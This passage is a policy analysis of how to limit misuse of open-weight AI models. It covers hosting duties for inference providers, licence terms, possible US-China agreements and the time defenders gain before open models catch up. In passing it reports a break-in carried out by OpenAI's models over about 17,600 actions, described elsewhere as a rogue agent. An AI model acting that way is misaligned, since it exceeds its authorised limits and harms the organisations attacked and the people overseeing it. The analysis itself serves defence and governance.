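Inference providers handle enough traffic to make duties on them worthwhile. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion fragments of text a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*).

Large hosts currently promise little about the safety of these models. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but Just Security found no similar public claim by Amazon or Google about any Chinese model. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess the risks.

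An inference provider could apply most of the access controls that the developer of a closed model uses. Providers would also need to share information about serious abuse, so that a banned customer couldn't switch to another host. Duties like these would clarify who is responsible for preventing misuse. Tse and colleagues describe that responsibility as unsettled when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

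Partial adoption does less damage with rules for hosting models than with rules for publishing them. A provider that refuses to monitor its customers can serve only as many people as its computers can handle. It also has to collect payment, and a government with jurisdiction over it can shut it down. A rule that covered three-quarters of hosting capacity would probably not stop three-quarters of attackers, since they would look for providers it didn't cover. But it could raise their costs and push them towards less reliable services.

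These duties would mainly stop people who can't afford to run a large model themselves. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that means nearly everyone outside well-funded organisations. The duties might also catch large automated campaigns, but providers couldn't identify them by volume alone. Vapor Panda's planning agents processed 1.4 billion tokens in one break-in, which would be less than 1/28,000 of a day's traffic at Fireworks. A provider would have to examine what individual accounts were doing, and customers who chose an open-weight host for privacy might object.

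Common rules would not affect a state agency with its own servers or a criminal group that rents computers and installs the model itself. Stolen accounts and resold access would also remain a problem, as they are for closed models.

Badly designed filters could also hurt defenders. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July after closed models failed to help it analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, which had taken about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a post on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) advises security teams to set up a private copy of an open model in advance. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in promoting open models, but if every host had to apply the same filters as the closed services, a company without a private copy might have no usable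 model during an attack. Providers would need a way to verify security teams in advance.

The voluntary standards that the Just Security article proposes for hosts have a precedent in a US guideline on protecting sensitive government information, which later became a condition of defence contracts. Large cloud companies want government business, so a similar standard for hosted models could spread fairly quickly among them. It would have less influence on small providers without such contracts.

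### Licences

The developer of an open-weight model can attach legal conditions to its use, but the conditions on recent Chinese models are mostly commercial. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, companies can use the model internally without restriction, and providing chatbots for their own customers doesn't count as selling access.

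Terms like these could stop a large, law-abiding cloud company from hosting the model without Moonshot's consent. Moonshot could choose to improve safety by making filtering and monitoring a condition of each agreement. But the article in Just Security points out that customers might never see what a host had agreed to. Small providers don't need an agreement, and they may have the fewest staff to look for misuse.

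Attackers have little reason to obey a licence. To enforce one, Moonshot would have to identify an anonymous user and then sue, perhaps in another country, over the use of a file it can't retrieve. Tse and colleagues also note that the original licence's restrictions often get lost when somebody uploads a modified version of a model.

Stricter terms may also send users to a model with looser ones. GLM-5.3's licence adds one condition for companies that sell access, while its smaller sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use. By 2 September the Flash version had 441,348 downloads and the full model 94,403, according to noze.it's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*. Size probably explains more of this difference than the licences do, since Flash has fewer than half as many parameters and is cheaper to run. Still, a developer that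 puts careful terms on its flagship and almost none on a popular smaller version can't expect the stricter licence to control much.

### What the United States and China could agree on

Talks on AI between the United States and China have led to an agreement, but a vague one. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The countries held their first formal AI dialogue in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The leaders then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

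At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Euronews headline from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests they remained far apart. A channel for incidents is useful after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what developers may publish. The "minimum guardrails" may or may not include a rule on releasing open weights.

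China would also give up more than the United States under a joint limit on releases. Its developers lead in open weights, and Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. On the figures above, restraint by American developers alone gains no time, so the United States could offer little in return on open weights. It would have to offer something else, such as access to chips, but BigGo Finance notes that Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting.

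Mutual suspicion makes common rules harder to agree on. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the US Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions over this practice. The Just Security article argues that the United States should test Chinese models for safety and also "degrade" the companies that make them. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American safety standard served the second aim. Joint testing with other governments might help a little, and the article recommends it partly because Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss as protectionism.

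Chinese developers have also given some reason for hope by taking steps without a treaty, such as Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of hacking data. These steps are weak evidence that voluntary restraint works, because very capable hacking models still reached the public, but they are better evidence that these companies would not find a modest common rule strange.

The two governments could build on Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. They could agree on a minimum delay, perhaps six months, for models above an agreed level of hacking ability, with outside testing before release. Compliance would be easier to check than with a promise about secret research, because anyone can see when weights appear and test them. But a violation would become visible only once it was too late to reverse, so each government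 would have to supervise its own developers before release and trust the other to do the same.

### Using the months before a model is public

If nobody can agree on a rule, defenders still have the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the clearest attempt to use that time. The head start that Fasano and colleagues describe lasted between four and five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

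The value of a head start depends mostly on how fast people repair the flaws they find. In this invented example, defenders find 10,000 flaws on the day a closed model comes out, and repairs halve the number remaining at regular intervals. The table shows how many flaws would remain when an equally capable open-weight model came out.

| Time for repairs to halve the number of flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
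|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2,500 | about 880 |
| 12 months | about 7,940 | about 6,670 |

With fast repairs, three more months would remove about 65% of the flaws that remained after four. With slow repairs they would remove only 16%. So the time gained by binding Chinese developers, which would take a great deal of diplomacy, might achieve less than helping maintainers and their customers install fixes sooner. The two also work well together, since a longer delay is worth more when repairs are fast. (The example ignores new flaws, and the fact that a published fix can show attackers where the old flaw was.)

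Defenders would need early access to the strongest closed models, on terms that allow security work. Hugging Face had no such access in July. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that restrictions on security work will push customers towards Chinese developers. If that happens, American safeguards would help spread open-weight models that lack them.

Somebody also has to pay for the repairs. In July, more than forty technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, according to HWSW's *AI-biztonsági szövetség alakult az Nvidia vezetésével* (2026). They also plan to share threat information and develop standards for making AI systems harder to attack. This should help organisations with the security staff to use the tools, but it will do less for a small hospital with old equipment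 and nobody to update it, or for volunteers who suddenly receive hundreds of reports about their software.

Organisations had years to fix the old weaknesses behind the autumn's AI-assisted attacks in Britain and did not, which is a reason to doubt that they will use a short lag well. But because those weaknesses were old, much of the necessary work is ordinary maintenance, which they can do without any advanced model.

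The lag is least useful against biological weapons, since defences can take years to develop. Governments could still use the time for measures that don't depend on knowing the specific threat. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop someone from obtaining dangerous material whichever model had advised them. These checks also need common rules, because a customer could look for a supplier in a country that doesn't require them. But DNA companies can keep refusing orders after a developer has made the irreversible decision to publish a model's weights.
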